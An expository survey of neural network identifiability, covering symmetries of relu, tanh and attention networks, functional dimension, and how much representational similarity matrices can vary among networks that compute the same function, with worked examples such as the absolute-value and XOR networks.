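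ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

If an activation function satisfies an identity that lets us replace one neuron with two, we can apply it repeatedly to get infinitely many networks of different sizes that compute the same function. Vlačić and Bölcskei call such identities affine symmetries of the activation function.

"Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability" proves that the affine symmetries of the activation function can turn any network into every other network with the same function, unless some network "with no internal symmetries" outputs zero for every input. The layers of such a network would cancel by a coincidence that no identity of the activation function explains. The paper shows that no such network exists for tanh, so the symmetries account for all tanh networks with the same function, at any depth, provided every neuron contributes to the output. The theorem assumes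 that we know the function on its entire domain, and it gives no procedure for finding the weights.

### One hidden layer of relu neurons

Relu neurons are not linearly independent in the way tanh neurons are, because relu(t) − relu(−t) = t. If we flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias, the output changes by a linear function plus a constant. Several neurons can flip together if their linear functions cancel, since the output bias can absorb the constant. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs:

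relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + relu(−x₁ − 1) + relu(−x₂ − 1) − 6
= relu(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + relu(x₁ + 1) + relu(x₂ + 1) − 10.

Both sides give −6 at (0, 0) and −2 at (3, 3). Positive rescaling can't reverse a neuron's direction, and reordering the neurons doesn't make their directions match, so the two networks are on different orbits.

Ramakrishnan proves that, for one hidden layer, this is the only other kind of coincidence besides neurons that are constant, have outgoing weight zero, or are positive multiples of each other. The proof uses the fact that each neuron makes a crease in the function where its input crosses zero, and only a neuron whose input crosses zero in exactly the same place can cancel that crease.

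For a network with one output, the orbit fills the fibre if three conditions hold. Every outgoing weight aᵢ must be non-zero. No neuron's incoming weights and bias may be a multiple of another's. And the vectors aᵢwᵢ, each multiplied by 1, −1 or 0, must add up to zero only when every multiplier is 0. Almost every parameter setting satisfies all three. The absolute-value network does not, since its incoming weights are 1 and −1, but its two-neuron fibre is a single orbit even if we allow biases. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

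### Hidden symmetries in deeper relu networks

With a second hidden layer, coincidences no longer require exact equations between weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetry" for any redundancy beyond reordering and positive rescaling, and describe four ways it can arise:

- A neuron never fires, and still doesn't after small changes to its weights. A second-layer neuron receives only non-negative signals, so it never fires if its weights and bias are all negative. With five inputs and random signs, this happens to one neuron in 64.
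- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later layer flattens distinctions that earlier layers made, and some earlier parameters stop mattering.
- The signals that reach a neuron all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so its weights can change in directions that these signals never explore.

Because the first layer's outputs are non-negative, a second-layer neuron can also be always on, meaning that its input to relu is never negative. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, call such neurons linear, because relu leaves their values unchanged. Suppose the first layer computes relu(x) and relu(−x), and two second-layer neurons have incoming weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). With outgoing weights ⅓ and ⅓, the network computes |x|. Adding a tenth of the second neuron's incoming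 weights to the first's gives (2.1, 1.2), and changing the second outgoing weight to 0.3 restores |x|. The weights of two linear neurons can be mixed like those of neighbouring linear layers, as long as their incoming weights stay positive. The same mixing works for every network whose second-layer weights and biases are positive, and those networks fill an open region of parameter space.

Such a redundancy can exist even when every neuron is needed. If the network has two outputs, one for each second-layer neuron, we can't remove any neuron, but we can still mix the two second-layer neurons. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* proves the general point by constructing an open set of minimal parameter settings with continuous hidden symmetries. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, by contrast, minimal settings are identifiable up to reordering neurons and flipping their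 signs.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick also present a proof that, if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of parameter settings with positive measure has no hidden symmetries. The proof relies on a lemma in the paper's appendix that Ramakrishnan's two-input example contradicts. The later paper *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* announces a stronger theorem, which requires only two or more inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer. If its proof is correct, the earlier existence result still holds for networks with at least two inputs, despite the flawed lemma.

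### Functional dimension

Functional dimension counts the independent ways a network's function can change under small changes to its parameters. For any finite list of inputs, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters form a matrix, the Jacobian. The functional dimension is the largest rank this matrix can have over all such lists.

The two-neuron network for |x| has four parameters. Its outputs at 1 and −1 are a₁|w₁| and a₂|w₂|, and every other output is a multiple of one of these, so the rank is 2 however many inputs we add. A relu network of this size cannot have a higher rank, because rescaling each hidden neuron changes the parameters in one direction without changing the outputs. In general, the maximum rank is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. The stronger existence theorem implies that every architecture it covers reaches this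 maximum for some choice of parameters.

In the experiments for *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, the researchers drew 5,000 random initialisations of each architecture and estimated how many had the maximum functional dimension:

| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

They conclude that the chance of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero with depth and rises towards one as width and input dimension grow together. This extrapolates a long way from networks this small. Any particular list of inputs can only underestimate the rank, so the true percentages may be higher. Full functional dimension rules out only continuous hidden symmetries, because a calculation based on small changes can't detect an isolated alternative such as Ramakrishnan's flipped network.

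Functional dimension is constant on each orbit, but Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, give examples of fibres on which it varies. This can happen when we add biases and a third neuron, with outgoing weight zero, to the absolute-value network. If the third neuron computes relu(x + 5), a small change to its outgoing weight puts a crease in the function at x = −5, which no small change to the other parameters can do. If it computes relu(x), changing the first neuron's outgoing weight has the same effect. The first network therefore has a higher functional dimension than the second, although both compute |x|.

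### What "generic" means

A result that holds for generic parameters usually holds for all of them except a set of measure zero, such as the solutions of a polynomial equation. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being in that set. Reducible tanh networks with one hidden layer form such a set. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) gives a stronger result for deep residual networks with polynomial activations of degree at least five. If the polynomial's coefficients are also generic, almost every parameter setting is the only one with its function, so even reordering neurons is not a symmetry.

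The existence theorems for deep ReLU networks are weaker, because an open set has positive probability under a random draw but that probability can be tiny. These papers also call a setting "generic" if its neurons' boundaries cross in the expected way and certain products of its weight matrices have the highest possible rank. Almost every setting is generic, but a generic setting isn't necessarily identifiable. Some earlier theorems show only that a setting is identifiable among generic parameters, so a non-generic setting might still compute the same function.

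### Are trained networks exceptional?

We can't dismiss the exceptional set just because it has measure zero, since training doesn't draw weights at random from a continuous distribution. For example, if two neurons start with identical weights, ordinary gradient descent gives them identical updates, so they remain duplicates.

Overparameterised networks give a stronger reason for caution. Suppose an irreducible tanh network with five neurons computes the target exactly, and we train one with twenty. If training succeeds perfectly, the larger network must be reducible, and therefore in the exceptional set, because an irreducible network with twenty neurons can't compute the same function as one with five. If the fit is only approximate, the network may be irreducible, and its function then determines its weights up to reordering and sign changes. But the differences in output that distinguish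 it from networks with other weights may be too small to measure.

Parameter settings with hidden symmetries are common in deep ReLU networks, judging by the percentages at random initialisation. There is little direct evidence about trained networks. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the Jacobian's rank on the training and test inputs correlates with the complexity of the learning task. This suggests that the amount of redundancy after training depends on the task as well as the architecture. The correlation doesn't show how much of that redundancy preserves the function on every input, rather than only on the training and test inputs.

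### What is known for deep relu networks and transformers

Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe the complete fibre of generic parameters for relu networks with two hidden layers and a bottleneck architecture, and give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function. In their analysis, if a second-layer neuron is active somewhere along a first-layer boundary, every generic network with the same function must have that boundary too. Otherwise, the boundary leaves no crease in the output and may be free to move.

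Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network isn't. They write that a general description of the fibres of networks with more than one hidden layer remains unknown. Three months earlier, *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) claimed to have found a complete set of symmetries for deep ReLU networks, including some that span many layers. The two statements are compatible if "complete" means that the symmetries connect all networks with the same function, because knowing the symmetries doesn't by itself give the shape or dimension of a particular fibre.

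Konda (2026) proves the newest theorem for attention in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*. It covers stacks of single-head attention layers without masks, residual connections or feed-forward layers. Changes of basis leave the individual matrices undetermined, so the theorem concerns the product L of all the value matrices and each layer's score matrix Mᵢ, written in the coordinates of the original input. With softmax, the function determines L and every Mᵢ if L is non-zero and no Mᵢ + Mᵢᵀ is zero. Almost all weights satisfy these conditions, and no degenerate network computes the same function as one that satisfies them.

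The proof recovers the layers one at a time. If all tokens are identical, attention has nothing to mix, and L can be read from the output. If the tokens differ by a small amount ε, the first layer shifts their average by an amount of order ε² and passes on differences of order ε³. The second layer therefore shifts the average by an amount of order ε⁶, and the third by an amount of order ε¹⁸. These different orders separate the layers mathematically, but the later layers have very small effects. With four layers, the last score matrix affects no derivative at the zero input below the 55th.

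Identification fails completely if a layer makes all the tokens equal. With two tokens and three layers, this happens when M₂ᵀ = −M₂. The third layer then receives identical tokens, and its score matrix can be anything.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (January 2026) still listed deep non-linear attention as an open problem. Konda's result settles the single-head case for softmax and other analytic normalisers, but the multi-head case is still a conjecture. None of these theorems covers a complete transformer, with its residual stream, normalisation and feed-forward layers. The known symmetries of such a model give a lower bound on its fibre, and nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

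## How far can representations differ when the function is the same?

Researchers often compare representations using the representational similarity matrix (RSM). They give a network a fixed list of inputs, record the hidden activation for each, and take the inner product of every pair. With these activations as the columns of a matrix H, the RSM is HᵀH. Neuroscientists compute the same matrix from brain recordings, and often correlate the off-diagonal entries of two RSMs to judge whether two systems process the inputs alike. The RSM is convenient because reordering the neurons or rotating the hidden vectors leaves every inner product unchanged, so researchers don't have to match neurons between systems.

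Take the absolute-value network with incoming weights (1, −1), and the inputs 1, 2 and −1. Their representations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Now add a third hidden neuron, with a bias, that computes relu(x + 2) and has outgoing weight 0. The network still computes |x|, because the output ignores the new neuron. But the neuron responds to the three inputs with 3, 4 and 1, and this changes the whole RSM:

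| Pair of inputs | Original network | With relu(x + 2) added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 20 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and −1 | 0 | 4 |

The cosine similarity between the representations of 1 and −1 rises from 0 to 3/√20, or about 0.67. If we multiply the new neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10, the similarity rises to 0.99, and larger factors bring it as close to 1 as we like.

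Networks can also compute different functions with the same hidden representations. If we keep the two original hidden neurons and change the outgoing weights from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the network computes x instead of |x|, but the RSM is the same because the hidden layer hasn't changed.

### Linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute W₂W₁x. They prove that two such networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. They assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output, and describe every pair of weight matrices that fits the training data as well as possible.

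The hidden layer has to keep the input directions that matter for the task, but it can stretch and mix them in any way that W₂ can undo. It can also carry directions that are irrelevant to the task, as long as it has enough units for W₂ to cancel them. Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves, using a task in which the network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task while the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

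This freedom disappears if we also require small weights or small activations. Among all optimal networks, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same RSM. The same is true of those with the smallest sum of squared hidden activations plus squared outgoing weights. In both cases the hidden vectors can still rotate or reflect together, which doesn't change the RSM.

However, these two RSMs generally differ. The RSM for small activations reflects the structure of the targets. When the inputs are linearly independent, it is the matrix square root of the targets' matrix of inner products. The RSM for small weights reflects the structure of both the targets and the inputs. The two coincide if the inputs are whitened, meaning that the input directions are uncorrelated and equally strong.

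This matters for anyone who compares networks with each other or with brains. Braun and colleagues took random walks through the weights that solve a task and compared the networks' hidden layers along the way. When at least one of the two networks was free to use irrelevant directions, the correlation between their representational similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably, even if both computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant when both networks had minimum norm.

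They also tested linear predictivity, a common score in neuroscience that measures how well linear regression can predict one system's activations from another's. The score depended mainly on which kind of solution each network used, and much less on whether the networks' functions matched. The unconstrained networks best predicted the activations of networks with a different function, because their hidden layers carried more information about the input.

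### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

Nonlinear layers have fewer symmetries than linear ones, which might make their representations much less flexible. Theiss and colleagues study this for networks with one hidden layer. They define a feature as the list of one neuron's activations across the inputs. In the absolute-value network, the features are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The RSM is the sum of one matrix per neuron, and each matrix's entry for inputs i and j is the product of that neuron's activations on i and j.

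Their orbits include networks of different widths, so adding a neuron that doesn't affect the output counts as a symmetry. They show that every symmetry on their list changes the features in at most three ways, or undoes such a change:

- It adds a feature, as the neuron relu(x + 2) did.
- It duplicates a feature, as when two copies of relu(x) share the work with outgoing weights 0.3 and 0.7.
- It multiplies a feature by a non-zero number, as positive rescaling does.

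The RSM of a relu network then splits into an essential part and an auxiliary part. The neurons with a crease at a given place are essential if their contributions don't cancel, so that the crease remains in the function. The terms of all other neurons make up the auxiliary part. In the widened absolute-value network, relu(x) and relu(−x) are essential and relu(x + 2) is auxiliary.

Every network in the orbit needs at least one neuron at each surviving crease. But that neuron can face either way, so even the two neurons of the absolute-value network are not both compulsory. For example,

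|x| = 2 relu(x) + relu(5 − x) − relu(x − 5) − 5,

where the final constant comes from a neuron with a bias and no incoming weight. No neuron here computes relu(−x). The function determines where some of the creases must be, while rescaling can give each neuron's term any positive weight in the RSM, and the auxiliary neurons can be anything that cancels.

### Limits that don't depend on the function

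Networks in one orbit can differ in how well their RSMs correlate with a reference RSM, such as one from a brain recording. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations grows strictly with network width until it reaches its limits. These limits depend on the activation function, the inputs and the reference, but not on the function the network computes.

This is because we can add neurons with outgoing weight 0 to any network, as we did for |x|, and scale them up until the original neurons hardly affect the RSM. Two networks with unrelated functions can therefore approach the same RSMs. With P inputs, a network reaches these limits once it has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the narrowest network in its orbit. That is 44 extra neurons for ten inputs and 4,949 for a hundred.

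If the input vectors are linearly independent after a 1 is appended to each to account for the bias, then every orbit contains networks whose correlation with the reference is arbitrarily close to 1, and others whose correlation is arbitrarily close to −1. The proof relies on linear independence to build a relu neuron with any non-negative responses to these inputs. A neuron that responds equally to inputs i and j, and to no others, raises only one off-diagonal entry of the RSM, so we can set the whole pattern with enough such neurons.

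This condition can hold for at most d + 1 inputs of dimension d. Up to 785 images of 784 pixels each will usually satisfy it, so it covers many realistic comparisons. It fails for the inputs 1, 2 and −1 to the absolute-value network, because the three vectors (1, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 1) lie in a plane.

When the condition fails, some references may be impossible to match. Theiss and colleagues give an example with the inputs −1, 0 and 1, and a reference in which −1 and 1 are alike and 0 has nothing in common with either. No relu network has an RSM that correlates positively with this reference. If a neuron is active at both −1 and 1, it is also active at 0, where its response is the average of the other two, so the similarity between −1 and 1 can't exceed the average of their similarities to 0. The reference consists of the pairwise products of 1, 0 and 1, which are the outputs of |x| on the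 three inputs. The hidden layer of a relu network that computes |x| therefore can't reproduce the similarity structure of the network's outputs on these inputs.

Theiss and colleagues limit their claims to one hidden layer and don't claim that their symmetries account for the whole fibre. For relu, completeness follows from the crease argument behind Ramakrishnan's classification. Two networks with the same function must have the same surviving creases with the same strengths, which is enough to put them on the same orbit. In deeper networks, an incomplete list of symmetries can only understate how much representations vary, but it is a bigger problem for uniqueness results.

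### Two families of XOR networks

Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with the XOR task, which has four inputs, (±1, ±1), and asks whether the two signs differ. They trained 1,000 randomly initialized relu networks, each with two hidden neurons and an output bias, and 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². Ignoring differences in the order and scale of the neurons, they found six types of solution.

Three of the six types depend on the input only through u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and the other three only through v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The two most common types, which together account for 171 of the 296 networks, are absolute-value networks. One computes |u| − 1/√2 and the other 1/√2 − |v|. All six types give the right answers on the four inputs, but the types that depend on u compute different functions elsewhere from those that depend on v.

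Two of the less common types are simple enough to check by hand. One has hidden neurons relu(u) and relu(u + √2), and the other has relu(v) and relu(v + √2). On the four inputs, their RSMs have a correlation of −0.03. If we give the first network a third neuron, relu(v + √2), with outgoing weight 0, the correlation rises to 0.69. If we also triple that neuron's incoming weights and bias, it rises to 0.99. Neither change alters the function the first network computes. Someone who saw only the RSMs would probably conclude, wrongly, that both networks solve XOR in the same way.

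### Does training pick out a representation?

One objection to these constructions is that researchers compare trained networks, and training doesn't sample an orbit at random. For example, researchers don't find that training has produced an enormous neuron with no effect on the output. If training always ends in the same small region of each fibre, the rest of the fibre may not matter in practice.

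One argument for convergence is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks trained on hard enough tasks should end up with similar representations. Theiss and colleagues reply that this needn't hold for overparameterised networks, because harder tasks usually go with larger models, and the extra neurons can let representations differ again.

One representation can't work better than another in any way that depends only on the function, such as accuracy on new data or robustness to noisy inputs, because the function is the same across the whole fibre. Braun and colleagues prove the corresponding results for linear networks.

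Noise in the weights, however, can have different effects on networks that compute the same function. In the original absolute-value network, an error of 0.01 in the first outgoing weight changes the output at x = 1 by 0.01. After we rescale the first neuron by 10, the same error changes the output by 0.1, because it multiplies a larger activation. Large outgoing weights, in turn, amplify errors in the incoming weights. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues show that if the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the expected damage from small random errors in the weights grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared outgoing weights. The networks that best withstand such errors therefore have small activations, and they all share a single RSM. This is a reason why brains, whose synapses are noisy, might converge on similar representations, though it doesn't show that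 they do.

### Selection by minimum norm

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. Networks in the same fibre have the same training loss, so a network that minimises the loss plus the penalty must have the smallest sum of squares in its fibre. Theiss and colleagues ask when this condition determines the RSM.

Write w for the vector of a relu neuron's incoming weights and bias, and a for the vector of its outgoing weights. Positive rescaling leaves the product of their lengths, ‖w‖‖a‖, unchanged. The neuron's contribution to the sum of squares is ‖w‖² + ‖a‖², which is at least 2‖w‖‖a‖, with equality exactly when the two lengths are equal. Minimising the sum of squares therefore has three effects:

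1. Every neuron becomes balanced, with ‖w‖ = ‖a‖.
2. Neurons at the same crease stop working against each other, because cancellation costs weight and achieves nothing.
3. Auxiliary neurons shrink to zero.

Only the essential part of the RSM remains, and each crease now contributes to it in proportion to its strength in the function. The only freedom left is how to divide each crease between neurons facing one way and neurons facing the other. The theorem assumes that at least one such division reproduces the function exactly with the neurons available. If only one does, all minimum-norm networks have the same RSM, and it stays the same at every larger width.

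We can check this for |x|. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at x = 0. A neuron relu(wx) with outgoing weight a changes the slope there by a|w|, so these products must sum to 2 over all the neurons with a crease at 0. The sum of squared weights is then at least 2 × 2 = 4. The original network's sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is the minimum. The sum is 102.01 for the version rescaled by 10 and 9 for the version with relu(x + 2).

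At the minimum, all remaining neurons have their crease at 0. Those active for positive inputs must supply a slope of 1, and those active for negative inputs a slope of −1, so the two groups contribute equally. Balance between incoming and outgoing weights then fixes the RSM, which is the same as the original network's, with cosine 0 between the representations of 1 and −1. The weights are still not unique. For example, we could replace relu(x) with two neurons, one with incoming and outgoing weights of √0.3 and the other with both weights equal to √0.7, without changing the RSM or the sum of squares, which is 4.

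Minimum norm doesn't always give a unique answer. The tent function relu(1 − |x|) rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Theiss and colleagues show that two different three-neuron networks compute it with the same minimum norm:

relu(x + 1) − 2 relu(x) + relu(x − 1) and relu(1 − x) − 2 relu(−x) + relu(−x − 1).

At x = 2, all three neurons of the first network are active and their contributions cancel, while all three neurons of the second are inactive. A network with six or more neurons can combine the two in any proportion, which gives a continuous family of RSMs. A sufficient condition for uniqueness is that the creases' contributions to the linear part of the function are linearly independent. This can't hold for a function with d inputs and m outputs if it has more than m(d + 1) creases. The tent function has one input and one output, so its limit is two, and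 it has three creases.

The representation also depends on which norm we minimise. Suppose we allow only two neurons and minimise squared activations on the inputs 1, 2 and −1 together with squared outgoing weights. The best incoming weight for the first neuron is then about 0.67 instead of 1, and the inner product of the representation of the input 1 with itself is 0.45 instead of 1. A different list of inputs would change this inner product again.

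### A balance that gradient flow conserves

Even without weight decay, training limits how far a network can move along its orbit. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Because rescaling a relu neuron by a factor c doesn't change the loss L, the derivative of L with respect to c at c = 1 is zero, which gives

w · ∂L/∂w − a · ∂L/∂a = 0.

Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −∂L/∂w and a at the rate −∂L/∂a. The rate of change of ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² is therefore −2 times the left-hand side of this equation, which is zero. So the difference between the squared lengths of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors stays constant throughout training.

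If every neuron starts with tiny weights, this difference starts close to zero and stays there under gradient flow, so all neurons stay nearly balanced. This excludes the construction at the start of this section, because the neuron relu(x + 2) with outgoing weight 0 has a difference of 1² + 2² − 0² = 5.

With larger initial weights, the same law preserves an imbalance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. One common rule draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. In a network with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, a hidden neuron's squared incoming length then starts at about 0.33 and its squared outgoing length at about 0.003. If the neuron's outgoing weights end up near zero, its incoming weights must still have a length of about 0.57. The neuron therefore still contributes to the RSM, although it has almost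 no influence on the output.

Weight decay makes the imbalance shrink exponentially at a rate set by the strength of the penalty. Real training also takes finite steps, which let the imbalance drift slightly. The law doesn't hold at all for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

### How close are trained networks to minimum norm?

Indirect evidence fits the idea that training from small weights ends somewhere near a minimum. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and found RSMs that reflected the digit classes. They then rescaled neurons, duplicated them, or added neurons with no outgoing weight, none of which changes the function. All these versions lost accuracy faster than the trained originals when noise was added to the weights, although duplication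 did less harm because the noise partly averages out. But the experiment compared the trained networks only with copies that the researchers had deliberately expanded, so we can't tell from it how far the originals were from the minimum.

The hidden representations of the same networks could also be changed greatly after training. Braun and colleagues altered one network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted class for every training image stayed the same. Keeping those predictions is a weaker requirement than keeping the function, which also includes the outputs on other images.

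The "Platonic representation hypothesis" is that different networks tend towards a shared representation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) gives theoretical support for this in one model, a deep linear network embedded in a larger network, where the alignment is perfect. It attributes the alignment to entropy maximisation during training, not to any previously proposed explanation. The result shows that training can select a representation much more strongly than the task does, but it does not establish whether the same mechanism dominates in ordinary nonlinear networks.

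Recurrent networks, which feed their hidden state back into themselves at each time step, can solve the same task with different representations. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) notes that standard training tends to find prototypical solutions to classic neuroscience tasks. It then trains new networks with a penalty for activity that is linearly predictable from that of earlier ones. These networks also solve the tasks, but with different representational geometry and dynamics. The usual solutions therefore depend partly on the training procedure and are not forced by the task.

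By contrast, Huang and Rajan (2026) report that recurrent networks with equal performance can develop very different internal solutions. Their paper, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. Networks can perform equally well on a task without computing the same function, as the XOR networks show, so some of this variation may be in what the networks compute. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary training reliably leads to one representation.

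A network may have the minimum norm for its exact function and still be close to a function that needs a much smaller norm. In a typical trained network, no two neurons have exactly the same crease, so none can be merged or cancelled, and balancing the neurons is enough to reach the minimum.

For example, we can add two neurons to the absolute-value network, relu(x + 2) with outgoing weight √5 and relu(x + 2.001) with outgoing weight −√5. Both are almost perfectly balanced, and together they change the output by less than 0.003 at any input. The sum of squares rises from 4 to about 24, which is close to the minimum for the new function, and the cosine between the representations of 1 and −1 rises from 0 to 0.79. Weight decay would favour removing this pair, because that greatly reduces the sum of squares and barely changes the output. Conservation of balance doesn't favour removing it, so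 knowing that a network's neurons are balanced isn't enough to trust its RSM.

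## What do a network's outputs determine about its representations?

When we added the neuron relu(x + 2) with outgoing weight 0 to the absolute-value network, its whole RSM changed, but some facts about the hidden layer stayed true. For example, the inputs 1 and −1 still had different representations. To find out which facts always stay true, we have to compare a network with every other network that computes the same function.

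### When a property belongs to the function

We can split a network into a representation map h, which turns an input into hidden activations, and a head c, which turns those activations into an output. The network's function is then f(x) = c(h(x)). Sevetlidis's criterion is that the function determines a property of h exactly when the property has the same value for every admissible pair (h, c) with that function. We can then find the value from the function alone by checking any such pair. A rule that uses only the function must give the same answer for all these pairs, so it can't recover a property that differs between them. This criterion is close to a definition of "determined by the function", and which properties meet it depends on which networks we admit.

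Whether a function determines a property of a network's representations can depend on which networks we allow. For example, |x| doesn't change when we flip the sign of x, but in any relu network with one hidden layer that computes |x|, the hidden layer must differ between x and −x for some x. If relu(wx + b) = relu(−wx + b) for every x, then w = 0, so a hidden layer that didn't depend on the sign would be constant. If we allow two hidden layers, |x| no longer determines whether the second one depends on the sign. That layer could be a single neuron that computes |x|, which is the same for x and −x, or it could also include a neuron that copies relu(x) and has outgoing weight 0, which changes the layer but not the output.

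Sevetlidis uses the same trick in general. We append any extra quantity q(x) to the representation and let the head use only the original part. The function stays the same, but three properties that researchers often attribute to good representations can all fail:

- *Compression.* If q(x) is the input itself, the new representation has discarded nothing.
- *Invariance.* If q(x) changes when we rotate an image, so does the new representation, even if the old one didn't.
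- *Absence of nuisance information.* If q(x) records the background of a photograph, the new representation contains the background, although the label doesn't depend on it.

Sevetlidis also measured these changes with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations without changing the network. On OfficeHome, a collection of object images in several visual styles, a probe identified the style from the original representation with 66.7% accuracy. After Sevetlidis appended the style label to the representation, the probe reached 100%, and the network's classifications did not change. The perfect score was to be expected because the label was now one of the probe's inputs, so the experiment only illustrates the algebra.

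A second experiment compared networks that researchers might train in practice, rather than ones built as counterexamples. The networks classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, with the background as the nuisance. Five training methods gave average test accuracies between 87.7% and 89.0%. Ordinary training produced representations with an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions they use substantially) of 35.7, while two methods that penalise or limit information produced 1.9 and 1.8. This result is weaker than the algebraic one because the networks had similar accuracy but did not compute the same function, though it does show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to compression in practice.

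Restricting the admissible class can make a property identifiable again. If the head is injective, meaning that different representations always give different outputs, a rotation-invariant function must have a rotation-invariant representation. The head of the absolute-value network isn't injective because it adds the two activations, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1. A linear head with enough independent outputs is injective, so the function then determines much more about the representation.

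### The last layer

Most classifiers and language models end with a linear readout. The last hidden vector γ(x) has d coordinates, and a matrix Λ with n rows turns it into n scores, one for each class or token. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a theorem about two such networks with the same d. Let γ and Λ belong to the first network, and γ\* and Λ\* to the second. Assume that

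- the vectors γ(x) span the whole d-dimensional space as x runs over the inputs being compared,
- Λ and Λ\* both have rank d, and
- the scores agree, so Λ\*γ\*(x) = Λγ(x) for every one of these inputs.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G with γ\*(x) = Gγ(x) for all these inputs, and Λ\* = ΛG⁻¹. The networks can have entirely different architectures below the last layer.

The proof has four steps.

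1. Since Λ has rank d, we can choose d of its rows that are linearly independent. They form an invertible d × d matrix P. Let Q be the matrix of the same rows of Λ\*.
2. Q is also invertible. If some weighted sum of its rows were zero, the same weighted sum of the scores would be zero for every input. The corresponding sum of the rows of P would then have inner product zero with every γ(x). Because the γ(x) span the space, that sum would have to be zero, but the rows of P are independent.
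3. The chosen scores agree, so Qγ\*(x) = Pγ(x), and therefore γ\*(x) = Q⁻¹Pγ(x). This gives G = Q⁻¹P. No other matrix works, because two linear maps that agree on a spanning set are equal.
4. Substituting back gives (Λ\*G − Λ)γ(x) = 0 for every x. Spanning again forces Λ\*G = Λ.

The proof never uses the assumption that Λ\* has rank d, since step 2 proves it. We can check the conditions by writing the scores in a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. The conditions hold exactly when this table has rank d.

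For example, if the absolute-value network has a second output that computes x with outgoing weights (1, −1), the table of scores then has rank 2, which equals the number of hidden neurons. Any other network that computes |x| and x linearly from two hidden units must have hidden activations that are an invertible linear map of (relu(x), relu(−x)), such as (|x|, x).

If the readout has biases, the hidden vectors can also shift by a constant, because changing the biases can cancel the shift. Lee and Kondor handle this case by appending a 1 to every hidden vector and applying the theorem in d + 1 dimensions. The two representations then differ by an invertible affine map.

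With softmax, two networks that give the same probabilities may have scores that differ by a shift that depends on the input but is the same for every output. Subtracting the first output's score from all the others removes this shift, and the theorem then applies to the differences between rows of Λ. These differences must have rank d, which requires at least d + 1 outputs. The conclusion for the hidden vectors is the same as before, but Λ\* equals ΛG⁻¹ with one fixed vector added to every row.

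The softmax result goes back to Roeder and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that models of this form have linearly identifiable representations. Lee and Kondor don't cite them. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues restate the theorem and list models it covers, including supervised classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and BERT. They note that the condition on the outputs is easy to meet in a language model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the dimension of its last hidden vector.

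### Why wide layers still have so much freedom

The rank of the readout explains why the theorem is consistent with the finding that networks with the same function can have almost unrelated RSMs. The absolute-value network has one output and two hidden neurons, so its readout has rank at most 1. Adding a third neuron, relu(x + 2), with outgoing weight 0 raises d to 3 but leaves the rank at 1.

When the readout's rank r is less than the hidden dimension d, the readout maps a (d − r)-dimensional subspace of hidden vectors to zero. We can add any vector from this subspace to a representation without changing the scores. In a classifier with 512 last-layer units and ten classes, the subspace has at least 502 dimensions. The function still determines the remaining r-dimensional part of the representation up to an invertible linear map, but that part is only a small share of what a representational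 similarity matrix (RSM) measures.

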